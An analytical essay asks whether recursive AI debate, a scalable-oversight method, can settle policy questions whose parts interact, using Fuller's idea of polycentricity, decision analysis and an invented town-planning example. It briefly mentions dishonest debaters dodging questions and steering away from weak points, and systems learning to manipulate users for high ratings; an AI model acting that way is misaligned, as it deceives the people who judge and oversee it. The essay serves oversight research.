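# Can recursive AI debate settle policy questions whose parts interact?

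## AI debate, recursive splitting and a worked policy example

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a human, or a weaker AI model in the human's place, judges which argued better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, mainly as a way to train AI systems. A system earns reward for winning debates, so if honest arguments win more often than dishonest ones, training should push the system towards honesty.

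In recursive debate, the debaters also split the answer into smaller claims, choose one of them to dispute, and repeat until they reach a claim that the judge can decide directly. This suits questions whose parts can be decided independently. In many policy questions, the right decision on one point often depends on what is decided on the others, and it is much less clear how recursive debate would work on them.

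### Why people cannot simply check the answer

Training an AI system requires some way to tell good output from bad. For some tasks, a program can do this, as when it scores a game of Go. For others, a person can show the system what to do, as with labelling photographs, or judge the result, as with a robot attempting a backflip. Irving and colleagues were concerned with answers that a person can neither produce nor judge, because any flaw is too subtle to see. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight.

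*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) listed economic policy among tasks "beyond human scale", along with advancing science and guarding a large computer network. No single person can understand enough of an economy to judge whether a policy decision was good. One could wait several years and look at growth, but a system that gets feedback so rarely learns very slowly. One could also reward something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, but the system may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

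In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many choices with more than one defensible option. It also has unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished work very hard to judge directly.

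Debate adds a second AI system to look for flaws in what the first one says. In the basic version, a zero-sum game, both systems see the question and each give an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge names a winner. The judge might, for example, choose the system that made the most useful true statement.

Irving and colleagues illustrated this with the choice of a holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows one line of argument until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind, and the judge never gets a list of everything relevant to choosing between Alaska and Bali.

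That one line of argument can stand in for all the arguments nobody made only if both debaters are strong and pick their best replies. It must also be true that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues called their central claim. They proved that under ideal conditions a judge of modest ability can settle a very large class of problems through debate (complexity theorists call it PSPACE), but they treated the central claim as something to test in each setting.

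Their own test was small. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. In a later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.61% after it, so they were still wrong on about two questions in five. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one condition, GPT-5.2 improved by about five and a half points, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped by about six, though that drop fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers could measure accuracy in both studies because the questions had known right answers.

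### From a claim to a question a person can answer

Unlike the holiday debate, which moves from reply to reply, a recursive debate moves from a whole to one of its parts. Counting prime numbers, another example from Irving and colleagues, shows how this works. Here is a small version with numbers chosen for illustration.

Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, but there are six. The judge does not want to test sixteen numbers, so Alice has to split her count. She says that there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The judge checks only that four and three make seven. If the total is wrong and the parts add up to it, at least one part must be wrong. Bob points to the range from 9 to 16, which Alice splits into two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob points to 9 to 12, and Alice says that there is one prime in 9 and 10 and one in 11 and 12. Bob points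 to 9 and 10, and Alice has to claim that 9 is prime. The judge knows that 9 is three times three, so Bob wins.

The judge has done four small additions and tested one number. This saves little work with sixteen numbers, but doubling the range adds only one more round, so a range of a million numbers takes about twenty rounds.

In every recursive debate, Alice starts with a claim, splits it into subclaims and says which of them are true. A rule called an aggregator turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim above them. Bob chooses a subclaim to dispute, Alice splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats to an agreed depth. The question at the bottom, called a leaf question, goes directly to the human judge. Each dispute over a subclaim is a sub-debate, which the judge decides without seeing the rest of the argument.

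*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate about software might move from the top-level question to one the judge can check. One AI system has written a large set of changes to a program, and another reviews them. The reviewer says that a certain function returns a wrong value. The author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to an outside library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge now only has to look up a version number, which doesn't require understanding the program.

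The whole procedure depends on the aggregator. Li and colleagues require that, given the correct answers to the subclaims, it return the correct answer to the claim. The simplest rule is "true if all are true". Another is a majority vote. Suppose a claim about a statistical method counts as true if most of the correct published papers on the subject support it. Each subclaim is then that a particular paper is correct and supports the method, and the aggregator counts the votes. All parties agree on the rule before the debate starts, and Li and colleagues also require that a human can easily verify that a proposed split satisfies the condition. Anybody can do this in the primes example, but for a policy somebody first has to specify the rule.

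The scheme is attractive because the judge has to look at so little. If every claim splits into three and the debate goes five levels deep, the full tree has 243 leaf questions, but one debate reaches only one of them. Bob must be able to tell which branch contains the error, and sometimes he cannot, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate of a hundred statements in which the human can follow only three at a time. The theory still holds in that case, but they thought people might judge less well when they see so little of the debate.

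*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports trials with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics questions. In free-form debates, the dishonest side dodged precise questions and steered the discussion away from its weak points. The researchers therefore moved to a structured, recursive format, in which both debaters state a set of claims, each may object to the other's, and the debate continues on one selected objection. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. This makes evasion harder, but it also makes the verdict on the original question depend on the small dispute that the debaters reach last.

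### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that debate has two close relatives. Both also rely on splitting. Factored cognition is the general idea of solving a hard task by dividing it into small tasks for people or models who each see little of the whole. Ought, a research organisation that wanted to use machine learning for deliberation, starts its *Factored Cognition* project from a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is enough time to look up facts and weigh some considerations, but too little to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. The experiment then lets this person hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. Every copy also gets 100 copies of its own, and so on.

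Ought left open what such a crowd could and could not do. But it did restrict the method by saying that contributions should be "small and mostly context-free". A task is no longer small if an assistant has to know what all the others are doing before answering.

Iterated amplification turns the thought experiment into a way of training a model. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to give that answer by itself, which makes it slightly better, and the person uses copies of the improved model to answer harder questions.

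Christiano and colleagues give an example close to town planning, in which a person must compare two designs for a public transit system. The comparison is split into which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. These questions are divided further into matters such as waiting times, disruption from construction and routes that serve particular groups badly. Christiano and colleagues say that combining the answers requires value judgments, for example about which risks are acceptable. They hoped the model would learn these judgments from watching how people combine the answers.

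Their experiments cannot show whether it would. They trained on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program split up the problems in place of a person. The method learned these tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues note that these results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world problems. They add that solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole.

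Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they considered the two nearly equivalent in theory. In practice, they differ in a way that matters for policy. In amplification, a person sees all the answers to the subquestions and decides what they mean together. In a recursive debate, the aggregator combines the answers by a rule fixed in advance, and the human judge rules on one leaf. Irving and colleagues wrote that letting one debater summarise all the evidence and the other attack any item in the summary works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they were not sure that it gives the right outcome in general.

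### A town with three decisions

Policy questions are especially hard because a policy affects many groups with conflicting interests, and the best choice depends on how much weight each group gets. They also have no known correct answers, so researchers can't measure a judge's accuracy as they did for the scientific discoveries.

Work on debate has mostly addressed easier questions. In 2025 the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched how a developer might use debate training to argue that a system is safe. The sketch covers questions about AI research and development and excludes any that involve value judgments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of debate as a training method for mathematics, similarly cautions that results may differ on tasks that involve value judgments or have no clear-cut right answer. These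 limits are sensible, but they leave open how debate would work on a policy question in which the choices also affect each other. The legal theorist Lon Fuller called such problems polycentric.

In an invented example of this difficulty, a town is considering whether to close its main street to cars (C), start a bus line (B) and build a car park at the edge of town (P). It can adopt any combination of these measures, including none, which gives eight possible packages. The numbers measure how much better or worse off each of three affected groups would be than today, in arbitrary units.

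| Package | Shopkeepers | Residents | Commuters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −3 | 2 | −3 | −4 |
| B | 0 | −4 | 1 | −3 |
| P | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| C and B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| C and P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B and P | 2 | −5 | 1 | −2 |
| C, B and P | 3 | −2 | 3 | 4 |

To keep the example simple, the last column adds the three groups' points together, treating a point as worth the same to each group. That is a value judgment too, and a town could reasonably make a different one.

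Closing the street alone does net harm, with a total of −4. Residents enjoy the quiet, but shopkeepers lose customers who came by car and commuters lose their route. Adding the bus line alone totals −3 because it puts buses on a street that is still full of cars. Doing both gives every group a gain of 2, for a total of 6, the highest in the table.

No real council has such a table, so real policy debates can't be checked against a known best answer. With the invented table, we can compare a debate's verdict with the best package. Suppose two AI systems debate the town's plan by splitting it into claims small enough for a human to judge, and each sub-debate runs without the others in view. The question is whether they would reach the best package, which is to close the street and start the bus line without the car park, and whether anyone would notice if they didn't.

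## What makes a problem polycentric

A court resembles an AI debate in that two sides argue and a judge decides, and lawyers ran into the town's difficulty long before AI debate existed. Fuller, who made it a well-known problem in law, argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that polycentric tasks, where the right decision on each choice depends on the others, do not belong in a court.

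*The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* took two decades to reach print. A discussion group at Harvard Law School read Fuller's first version in 1957, he expanded it for his students in 1959, and the *Harvard Law Review* later printed a version dating from 1961. According to *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (Allison, 1994), Fuller never officially published the paper himself but sent it to many people, and it influenced lawyers in England and North America.

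### Polanyi's framework of rods

Fuller took the concept from *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) by the chemist Michael Polanyi. *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020), an essay on Polanyi's idea, retells his main illustration, in which a weight hangs from a frame of straight rods joined at their ends, with the top joint fixed in place. Each rod's share of the strain depends on all the other rods, so calculating the strains exactly means solving for all of them together.

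Polanyi described a method of approximation for many problems of this kind, in which one deals with a single centre at a time, treats the others as fixed, and then moves on to the next. He thought that scientists, or buyers and sellers in a market, coordinate in much the same way, by adjusting to one another without a central planner. The economist Paul Frijters, replying to the essay, objected that social systems do react to change, but not always for the better.

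Either can happen in the invented town. Suppose the council starts from no change and considers one measure at a time. Closing the street would take the total from 0 to −4 and the bus line would take it to −3, so the council rejects both. The car park would take it to 2, so the council accepts it. If the council stopped there, it would have only a car park. But on a second round, closing the street raises the total to 3, adding the bus line raises it to 4, and dropping the car park then raises it to 6, which is the best package. If nobody had thought of a car park, the council would have rejected the closure and the bus line on every round, and the total would have stayed at zero.

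In political science, "polycentric" has a different meaning from Fuller's. Ostrom's *Polycentricity*, a study of metropolitan government, defines a polycentric order as one in which many units act independently and adjust to one another under general rules. That describes how a society organises its decision-makers, while Fuller was describing the problem they face. A town where one mayor decides everything has no polycentric order, but planning its street, bus line and car park is still a polycentric problem.

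### Fuller's examples

Fuller's first example was a will. A wealthy woman named Timken had left a mixed collection of paintings to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares", without saying which museum should get which paintings. If the Gallery gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. The museums didn't disagree about the facts, and a lawyer for one of them told the judge that they were good friends and would work it out. Fuller still thought that a court hearing would go badly, because neither side would have a clear issue to argue about when whether the Gallery should have the Cézanne depends on who gets the Renoir.

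He then imagined a socialist state in which courts set all wages and prices. Courts would be too slow, but Fuller was more concerned about the repercussions. A rise in the price of aluminium changes the demand for dozens of kinds of steel and plastic, and therefore their proper prices, and each of those changes has further effects. A rise of three cents a pound would have different effects from a rise of four or five cents, and might affect different people. So the court could not know whom to hear until it knew roughly what it would decide. The museums' case is simpler in this respect, since the same two parties have a stake however the paintings are shared.

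The invented town has a small version of the aluminium problem. Starting the bus line on its own leaves shopkeepers where they were, so there would be no reason to invite them to a hearing about it. But once the street is closed, the bus line takes them from −3 to 2. So whether the bus line affects shopkeepers depends on the street closure, which the hearing isn't about.

Fuller compared polycentric problems to a spider web. A pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others, and pulling twice as hard doesn't simply double those changes, especially if a weak strand snaps. So we can't work out the effect of a large change by scaling up the effect of a small one.

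His last example was a court that assigns football players to their positions. Playing Jones at quarterback would affect his teammates differently from playing him at left end. The same eleven men are affected whatever the court decides, and it could easily give each of them a hearing, but their positions would still interact.

### What the term does not cover

A problem can be polycentric even when its facts are easy to establish. In the town, everybody could know every number in the table and still be unable to say whether the bus line is a good idea until they knew about the street. Conversely, a murder with no witnesses may be very hard to solve, but the court still has only one question to answer. *Polycentricity* (Theil, 2015), a critique of Fuller written for a debate about environmental rights, also separates polycentricity from the difficulty of establishing facts. The distinction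 matters for AI debate because much of its promise lies in bringing out facts that a judge would otherwise miss.

The number of people affected doesn't determine whether a problem is polycentric. If a tax office has overcharged a million people in the same way, one argument settles whether they all get their money back. Theil, however, treats a vast number of affected people as one of the defining features of polycentricity. Fuller thought the number was significant, but wrote that it was more fundamental that each possible award could affect a different set of people.

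Polycentricity is also different from disagreement over values. Residents may argue for years over whether shops should open on Sundays, but that is one choice with two answers. The museums had almost nothing to disagree about and still had a polycentric problem. Most policy questions involve both polycentricity and disagreement over values, and in practice it can be hard to tell whether two people disagree because they value different things or because each has a different package in mind.

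Fuller thought that almost all cases have some polycentric elements, so the distinction is one of degree. Suppose a court holds that a railway was negligent because it did not build an underpass at a particular crossing. If the other crossings on the line are just like it, the railway should presumably build underpasses there too. But construction is dangerous, and building underpasses along the whole line might lead to more deaths, from blasting accidents for instance, than putting a "Stop, Look & Listen" sign at each crossing. In that case, a ruling that looks sound in a suit between one injured person and one railway would lead to more deaths overall.

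This is a slightly odd example of interaction. If the crossings are alike and the risks simply add up, then building even one underpass kills more people on average than it saves. The court misses this because future construction workers are not in the courtroom. The choices become linked because courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, so a ruling on one crossing is in effect a ruling on the whole line.

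### The argument against using courts

Fuller's argument depends on his view that adjudication guarantees litigants a chance to argue their case and requires the court to pay attention to what they say. A judge at a livestock fair is also supposed to be impartial, but the owners of the animals have no guaranteed chance to argue before him. Because litigants do, people expect a court's decision to make sense on general grounds. Other kinds of decision don't have to meet that standard. A farmer who swaps potatoes for onions can defend the swap by saying that it suited both sides, and voters don't have to give reasons at all. But if a judge gave no reasons that anyone could assess, the hearing would be a farce.

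The argument then has three premises:

1. In adjudication, the people affected take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments.
2. In a polycentric task, each possible award changes the issues and the people affected.
3. People cannot take part in this way if nobody knows the issues, or who is affected, until the judge has decided.

A court that takes on a polycentric task therefore cannot give the people affected a meaningful hearing. Someone who has prepared a case against a three-cent rise in the price of aluminium may have nothing useful to say about a four-cent rise, and the people whom that rise would hurt may not be at the hearing. Polycentricity comes in degrees, and Fuller thought that courts reach their limits only when the polycentric elements become "so significant and predominant" that argument no longer works.

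Abram Chayes challenged the picture of courts in the first premise. In "The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation" (1976), he described American lawsuits over matters such as segregated schools and prison conditions. Unlike traditional lawsuits between two parties about a past event, these involved many groups, the parties negotiated much of the remedy, and the judge might supervise it for years. So courts can deal with interacting choices, but partly by managing and bargaining, Fuller's alternatives to adjudication. That is less encouraging for recursive debate, in which the human judge's only task is to rule on one small claim.

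Other critics accept that some problems are polycentric but argue that they are far too common for the concept to identify what courts should avoid. Allison argued that polycentric disputes are more common than Fuller recognised, at least in cases about public administration. In "The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity" (2008), Jeff King argued more broadly that courts regularly decide polycentric questions in fields such as tax, which few people think courts should avoid. Theil suspects that lawyers use polycentricity selectively, as an objection to courts deciding human rights and environmental claims but not tax or private law cases.

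We think this criticism weakens Fuller's conclusion more than his concept. He had already said that almost every case has polycentric elements. But he gave no way to tell when a case has too many, so a lawyer can use the argument against nearly any ruling he dislikes.

Theil also argues that polycentric problems defeat other ways of making decisions. Managers, voters and negotiators also cause unintended consequences, make assumptions about the facts and force new problems into familiar patterns. A partial reply is that Fuller's complaint was specifically that argument stops working, and a coach can switch two players without hearing arguments from either. But the coach may still choose badly, and Theil finds no clear evidence that courts do worse than the alternatives. Markets can work badly for people with little bargaining power, and legislatures tend to favour majorities.

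Theil's main example is *Brown v Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. On its face the case was about the enrolment of a few children, but the ruling made every state law requiring segregated schools unconstitutional. Theil regards it as a polycentric issue that a court resolved successfully after legislatures had failed to do so in states that kept many black citizens from voting.

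The example is strong evidence that legislatures are not always a better place to settle a dispute, but weaker evidence that courts handle polycentric problems well, because a ruling can affect many people without involving interacting choices. Lawyers can argue whether a state may separate pupils by race as a question on its own. Deciding afterwards which pupils should attend which schools, and how they should get there, is much more like assigning football players. Judges in the lawsuits that Chayes described had to make those decisions.

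### Bargaining, management and dividing the pile

Fuller knew of only two suitable methods for problems that are too polycentric for a court. One is managerial direction, where someone with authority over the whole arrangement decides it, as a coach picks a team. The other is contract, where the parties trade until each is content. The museums could trade easily because each knew which combinations of paintings it wanted and neither had to prove that its taste was correct.

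A 1979 article in the Cato Institute's archive argued that American regulators had come to rely too much on court-like procedures and had neglected direct bargaining between interested parties. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared language models with novice human mediators in a simulated dispute over a mail-order jersey. The buyer wants a refund, the seller refuses, and each has left the other a bad review. Before they start, the participants divide 100 points among the issues to show how much they care about each, and the mediator then tries to help them find trades that benefit both. An AI mediator can look for such trades without establishing who is right about each issue.

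Fuller mentioned another way to divide the paintings, which a judge might be tempted to use. The Metropolitan splits the collection into two piles it considers equal, and the National Gallery picks one. An example with invented values shows why this can work better than deciding on each painting separately.

| | Renoir | Cézanne | Bellows | Renoir and Bellows together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
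| National Gallery | 6 | 6 | 2 | 12 |

Suppose a judge considers each painting on its own and gives it to the museum that values it more. The Gallery gets the Renoir, worth 6 to it. The Metropolitan gets the Cézanne and the Bellows, worth 10 to it if their values add up. The total is 16. Each of the three rulings looks right, but the judge has missed that the Bellows is worth another 6 to a gallery that already has the Renoir.

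If the Metropolitan divides instead, it can put the Cézanne in one pile and the Renoir and the Bellows in the other, since each pile is worth 7 to it. The Gallery picks the second pile, which is worth 12 to it, and the total is 19. Nobody has to work out how the values of the paintings interact, because the Gallery compares whole piles.

This doesn't help the town much, because a street that is closed to cars is closed for shopkeepers, residents and commuters alike. Unlike the museums, which can each take a pile home, the three groups can't each have the package they like best. They could bargain over which package to adopt, perhaps with compensation for whoever loses.

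Fuller also thought that courts could deal with some hidden interactions over time. If judges interpret precedents liberally and reformulate them when unforeseen problems arise, a later case can correct what an earlier one missed. For example, a court that had ordered one underpass could decide in the next crossing case that the first ruling had rested on special circumstances. Judges who apply precedents literally lose this ability, and Fuller thought adjudication should then have stricter limits. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares guiding AI systems with guiding judges, similarly counts flexibility in applying old laws to new situations among the main strengths of adjudication.

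This is close to Polanyi's method of going back over each centre in turn, and it has the same weakness. It only works if somebody returns to the earlier decisions while they can still be reversed at a reasonable cost. A council can drop a car park from a plan much more easily than it can remove one that has already been built.

### What carries over to AI debate

We have not found anyone who applies Fuller's argument to AI debate, so the comparison is our own. The closest legal comparison is in *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, which covers the rules on what lawyers may put before a jury. American courts can exclude relevant evidence if, for example, it is much more likely to prejudice or confuse the jury than to inform it. Developers might likewise train AI debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument, or have a mediator screen them out.

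Such rules could well improve debates, but they assume the issue is already defined. Under the American rules, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the outcome more or less probable. In the dispute over the Cézanne, nobody can say which facts matter until they know what happens to the other paintings.

Fuller's worry about participation seems less serious for AI debate than for courts. AI debaters could argue on behalf of commuters who have never heard of the council's plan. They could also work through a three-cent rise in the price of aluminium, then a four-cent rise, and identify who would lose from each. Fuller cared whether the people affected had a real part in the decision, but AI debate is meant to produce true answers, and it could reach the right answer about shopkeepers without hearing from any of them.

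It is easy to misrepresent absent people, though. *EJAI* (2026) describes a system for public disputes over data centres in which two AI personas receive the same evidence and the second responds to the first. The paper cites research showing that such personas can understate differences within a group and reflect stereotypes about it. An AI debater might therefore argue well for shopkeepers in general but overlook one whose customers all come by car. The system is meant to keep disagreements visible, and it leaves the judgment to the public.

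Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, argues that a legally binding decision in a construction dispute needs a human author who can own and answer for it. AI debate keeps a human judge, but Meliniotis is also concerned about human adjudicators who let an AI system summarise a case, because the system has then already selected what is important and the human becomes more of an editor than an author. The human judge in a recursive debate may see even less of the case. If the judge has ruled only on how many buses fit on the high street, they are not in any ordinary sense the author of the town's transport policy.

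The objection that there is no clear issue to argue about applies almost unchanged to AI debate. Debate experiments usually start with an issue that somebody has already made clear. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge decides which answer or claim is correct, and the study covers only fields in which researchers can check this. In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026), AI models play plaintiff, defendant and judge, and the judge must finish with "yes" or "no". Both designs are reasonable for the questions they study, but neither shows what happens when the correct answer to each question depends on the answers to the others.

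Recursive debate may even make this harder, because debaters must produce small, definite claims whether or not the problem contains any. According to Theil, one of Fuller's concerns was that judges recast polycentric issues to suit the patterns they are used to. A debater who splits the town's plan into separate claims about a street, a bus line and a car park does the same thing. If the judge is then asked only whether a bus line would improve the street as it is today, the correct answer is no, even though the best package includes a bus line.

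Debaters can make the issue clear again by adding the missing decision to the claim, as in "if the town closes the street, it should also start a bus line", or by arguing over complete packages of decisions. Either way, somebody has to choose which conditions or packages to debate. A judge who sees only one of the resulting sub-debates cannot tell whether that choice was a good one.

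## When the value of a set of choices can be added up from its parts

Fuller compared interaction to a spider web, but a council can't use that image to measure how much its choices interact. Decision analysts, who help organisations compare options with many features, have an exact test for when the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. This test matters for recursive debate because an aggregator that adds up separate verdicts on a plan gives the right answer only if the plan's value is such a sum.

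### Separable preferences and additive value

A person's preferences are separable if what they want on each issue doesn't depend on what happens on the others. Suppose someone wants the library open on Sundays whether or not the swimming pool gets a new roof, and wants the roof regardless of the library's hours. Their preferences on those two issues are separable. The preferences of the shopkeepers in the invented town are not separable, because they want the street closed only if there is a bus line.

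For residents, the value of a package comes very close to the sum of its parts. They gain from closing the street whichever of the other two measures are adopted. They never gain from the bus line or the car park, although they don't mind the bus once the street is closed. A council that cared only about residents could decide each measure on its own. It would close the street and reject the other two, and no other package would serve residents better.

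Even so, the residents' numbers don't add up. Closing the street is worth 2 to them and the bus line −4, which makes −2, but the two together are worth 2. Separability settles which option is better on each issue and leaves open by how much. That is enough to find the best package if the town may choose any combination. If it can afford only some of them, it has to compare packages that each give up something, and then it helps a great deal if value is additive:

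V(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Each x is the level of one attribute, such as cost, waiting time or a yes-or-no choice, and each v is the value of that level on its own. Additive value is the standard model in decision analysis. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, mention a study for the US Air Force that used this model to compare 43 systems on 134 attributes.

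Smith and Dyer's condition for using the model is mutual preferential independence, which they take from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook and earlier work by the economist Gérard Debreu. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's ranking of options that differ only in that group does not depend on the levels of the other attributes. The attributes are mutually preferentially independent if this holds for every group of them. With three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if they meet this condition.

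The condition covers groups of attributes as well as single ones because it also applies to trade-offs between attributes. If residents would accept a little more noise for a much shorter wait at the bus stop, they must accept the same trade whether parking is cheap or expensive. The theorem also assumes that attributes can vary by small amounts, as cost can. When the choices are yes-or-no, the condition is still necessary, but it is not always sufficient if there are five or more.

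Few possible rankings meet this condition. A person can rank the town's eight packages in 40,320 ways without ties. Preferences on each single measure are separable in 384 of these rankings, and only 96, or one in 420, meet the stricter condition of separability for every group of measures. People don't choose their rankings at random, so real preferences may well be separable much more often. But *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, a paper on voting over related issues, calls separability an "extremely demanding restriction".

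### Right answers that do not add up

Even when an additive value function exists, asking about one part at a time can produce the wrong numbers for it. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality (on a scale where 1 is perfect health), the square root of its length in years, and a measure of consumption. These attributes are mutually preferentially independent. An additive function exists because a product ranks options in the same order as the sum of its factors' logarithms.

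An analyst now asks this person which quality of life is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1. The natural answer is 0.6, but the additive function requires about 0.45. The analyst gets that answer by asking about trades. Starting from a life of 50 years, the person would give up 40 years to raise its quality from 0.2 to 0.45, and also 40 to raise it from 0.45 to 1, so the two improvements are equally valuable.

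An analyst who adds up the natural answers can rank the options wrongly. Suppose consumption is the same throughout and quality and length get equal weight. The sum then ranks a single day in perfect health above ten years at a quality of 0.5, although the person whose values it is meant to represent would much prefer the ten years.

The same could happen in a recursive debate. A judge who hears a sub-debate about noise alone may give a sensible answer, but on a scale that has no fixed relation to the one used for cost. Asking every judge to state a trade-off against the same thing, such as money, would help, but it makes each leaf question harder because the judge can no longer think about a single issue alone.

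### Calculating the interactions

An interaction effect is the part of a combination's value that is missing from the sum of its parts. If doing nothing counts as zero, the interaction between two measures is the value of doing both, minus the value of each done alone. For three measures, one subtracts the three single values and the three pairwise interactions from the value of doing all three. The totals for the town give these results:

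| Measures | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| C and B | 6 + 4 + 3 | 13 |
| C and P | 3 + 4 − 2 | 5 |
| B and P | −2 + 3 − 2 | −1 |
| C, B and P | 4 + 5 − 17 | −8 |

In the last row, the single values sum to −5 and the pairwise interactions sum to 17. Together they add up to 12, but the package is worth 4, so the three-way interaction is −8.

One formula now gives the value of every package. Let c, b and p each equal 1 if the town adopts the measure and 0 if it doesn't. Then

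V = −4c − 3b + 2p + 13cb + 5cp − bp − 8cbp

Decision analysts call this a multilinear form. They also use it for attributes that vary by degrees, under a condition that *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) calls utility independence. An attribute is utility independent if a person's preferences among gambles on it don't depend on the levels of the others. This is stronger than preferential independence, which concerns only outcomes that involve no risk. If each attribute on its own is utility independent of the rest, its effect on the total can grow or shrink with the levels of the others, and the product terms express this. Keeney had already shown in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) that the additive form is a special case of such formulas.

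With yes-or-no choices, a multilinear formula can fit any table, because it has one coefficient for every package except "none". The town's formula is therefore accurate but saves no work, since it uses seven numbers to describe seven packages. Such a formula becomes useful when most of its coefficients are zero.

The −8 is easiest to understand as the change in one pair's extra value when the car park is added. Closing the street and starting the bus line together are worth 13 more than the sum of their separate values if there is no car park, but only 5 more if there is one. A natural explanation is that the bus and the car park both give people who used to drive down the main street another way to reach it, so a town that has one gets less from adding the other.

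Leaving out this term would change the decision. A council that correctly worked out only the value of each measure and every pairwise interaction would expect all three measures together to be worth 12. It would choose them over the street closure and bus line, which are worth 6, even though all three together are actually worth 4.

The number of possible terms grows rapidly with the number of choices. Twenty choices have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,575 non-empty subsets in all, each of which could have its own term. If only single choices and pairs mattered, 210 numbers would give the value of every package. No debate could examine a million terms, so splitting up a large policy depends on most of them being close to zero.

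Some interactions depend only on the scale used to measure value. Taking logarithms turns the product of quality and length above into a sum, which removes the interaction and keeps the ranking of options the same. But rescaling cannot remove a reversal. Closing the main street does harm without a bus line and good with one, and this holds on any scale that keeps the packages in the same order. Reversals are therefore the greater problem for recursive debate.

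### Three sources of interaction

The bus line and the street closure interact causally, because one changes the other's effect. Traffic models or the experience of other towns can provide evidence about this interaction. AI debaters should be fairly good at arguing about it, as long as someone asks about the two measures together.

Choices also interact when they draw on the same limited resource. A library and a swimming pool may have no effect on each other, but a town with money for only one cannot sensibly approve both. *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) models voters who care about the total cost of all the proposals, and shows that this concern can make their preferences nonseparable. In the town's case, the values of the projects may still add up, but the spending limit prevents the town from deciding on each project alone. A judge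 who can see the full list of approved projects can check the limit with simple arithmetic.

The last source of interaction is distribution, because a burden can matter more to a group that already bears another. Suppose a waste depot and a night-time delivery route would each be a loss of 3 points for the same residents, and neither makes the other worse, so their combined loss is 6. A council might think it especially unfair to pile burdens on the same people, and so square each group's total loss. Each project then counts as −9 alone and the two together as −36, which is an interaction of −18.

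A traffic model would not show that interaction, because it comes entirely from how the council weighs losses. Two sub-debates could establish every fact about the depot and the delivery route without giving the judges a reason to mention the interaction. The town's table leaves such concerns out because it adds the groups' points together. Philosophers who think a consideration's moral importance varies with its context would expect such interactions to be common.

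### Voting on one issue at a time

Referendums are the best-studied case of people deciding the parts of a package separately. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, showed that when people vote yes or no on three propositions, the winning combination can be the one the fewest people voted for. In a simple version with three voters, one supports only the first and second propositions, another only the first and third, and the last only the second and third. Each proposition passes by two votes to one, though nobody voted for all three.

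In a manuscript on the same paradox, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker look for it in real ballots. Their data cover about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in November 1990, when voters faced 28 statewide propositions. No voter chose the winning side on all 28, which Brams and colleagues call "no great surprise". With 28 propositions there are about 268 million possible combinations of yes and no, so more than 99% of them would have had no votes whatever people thought.

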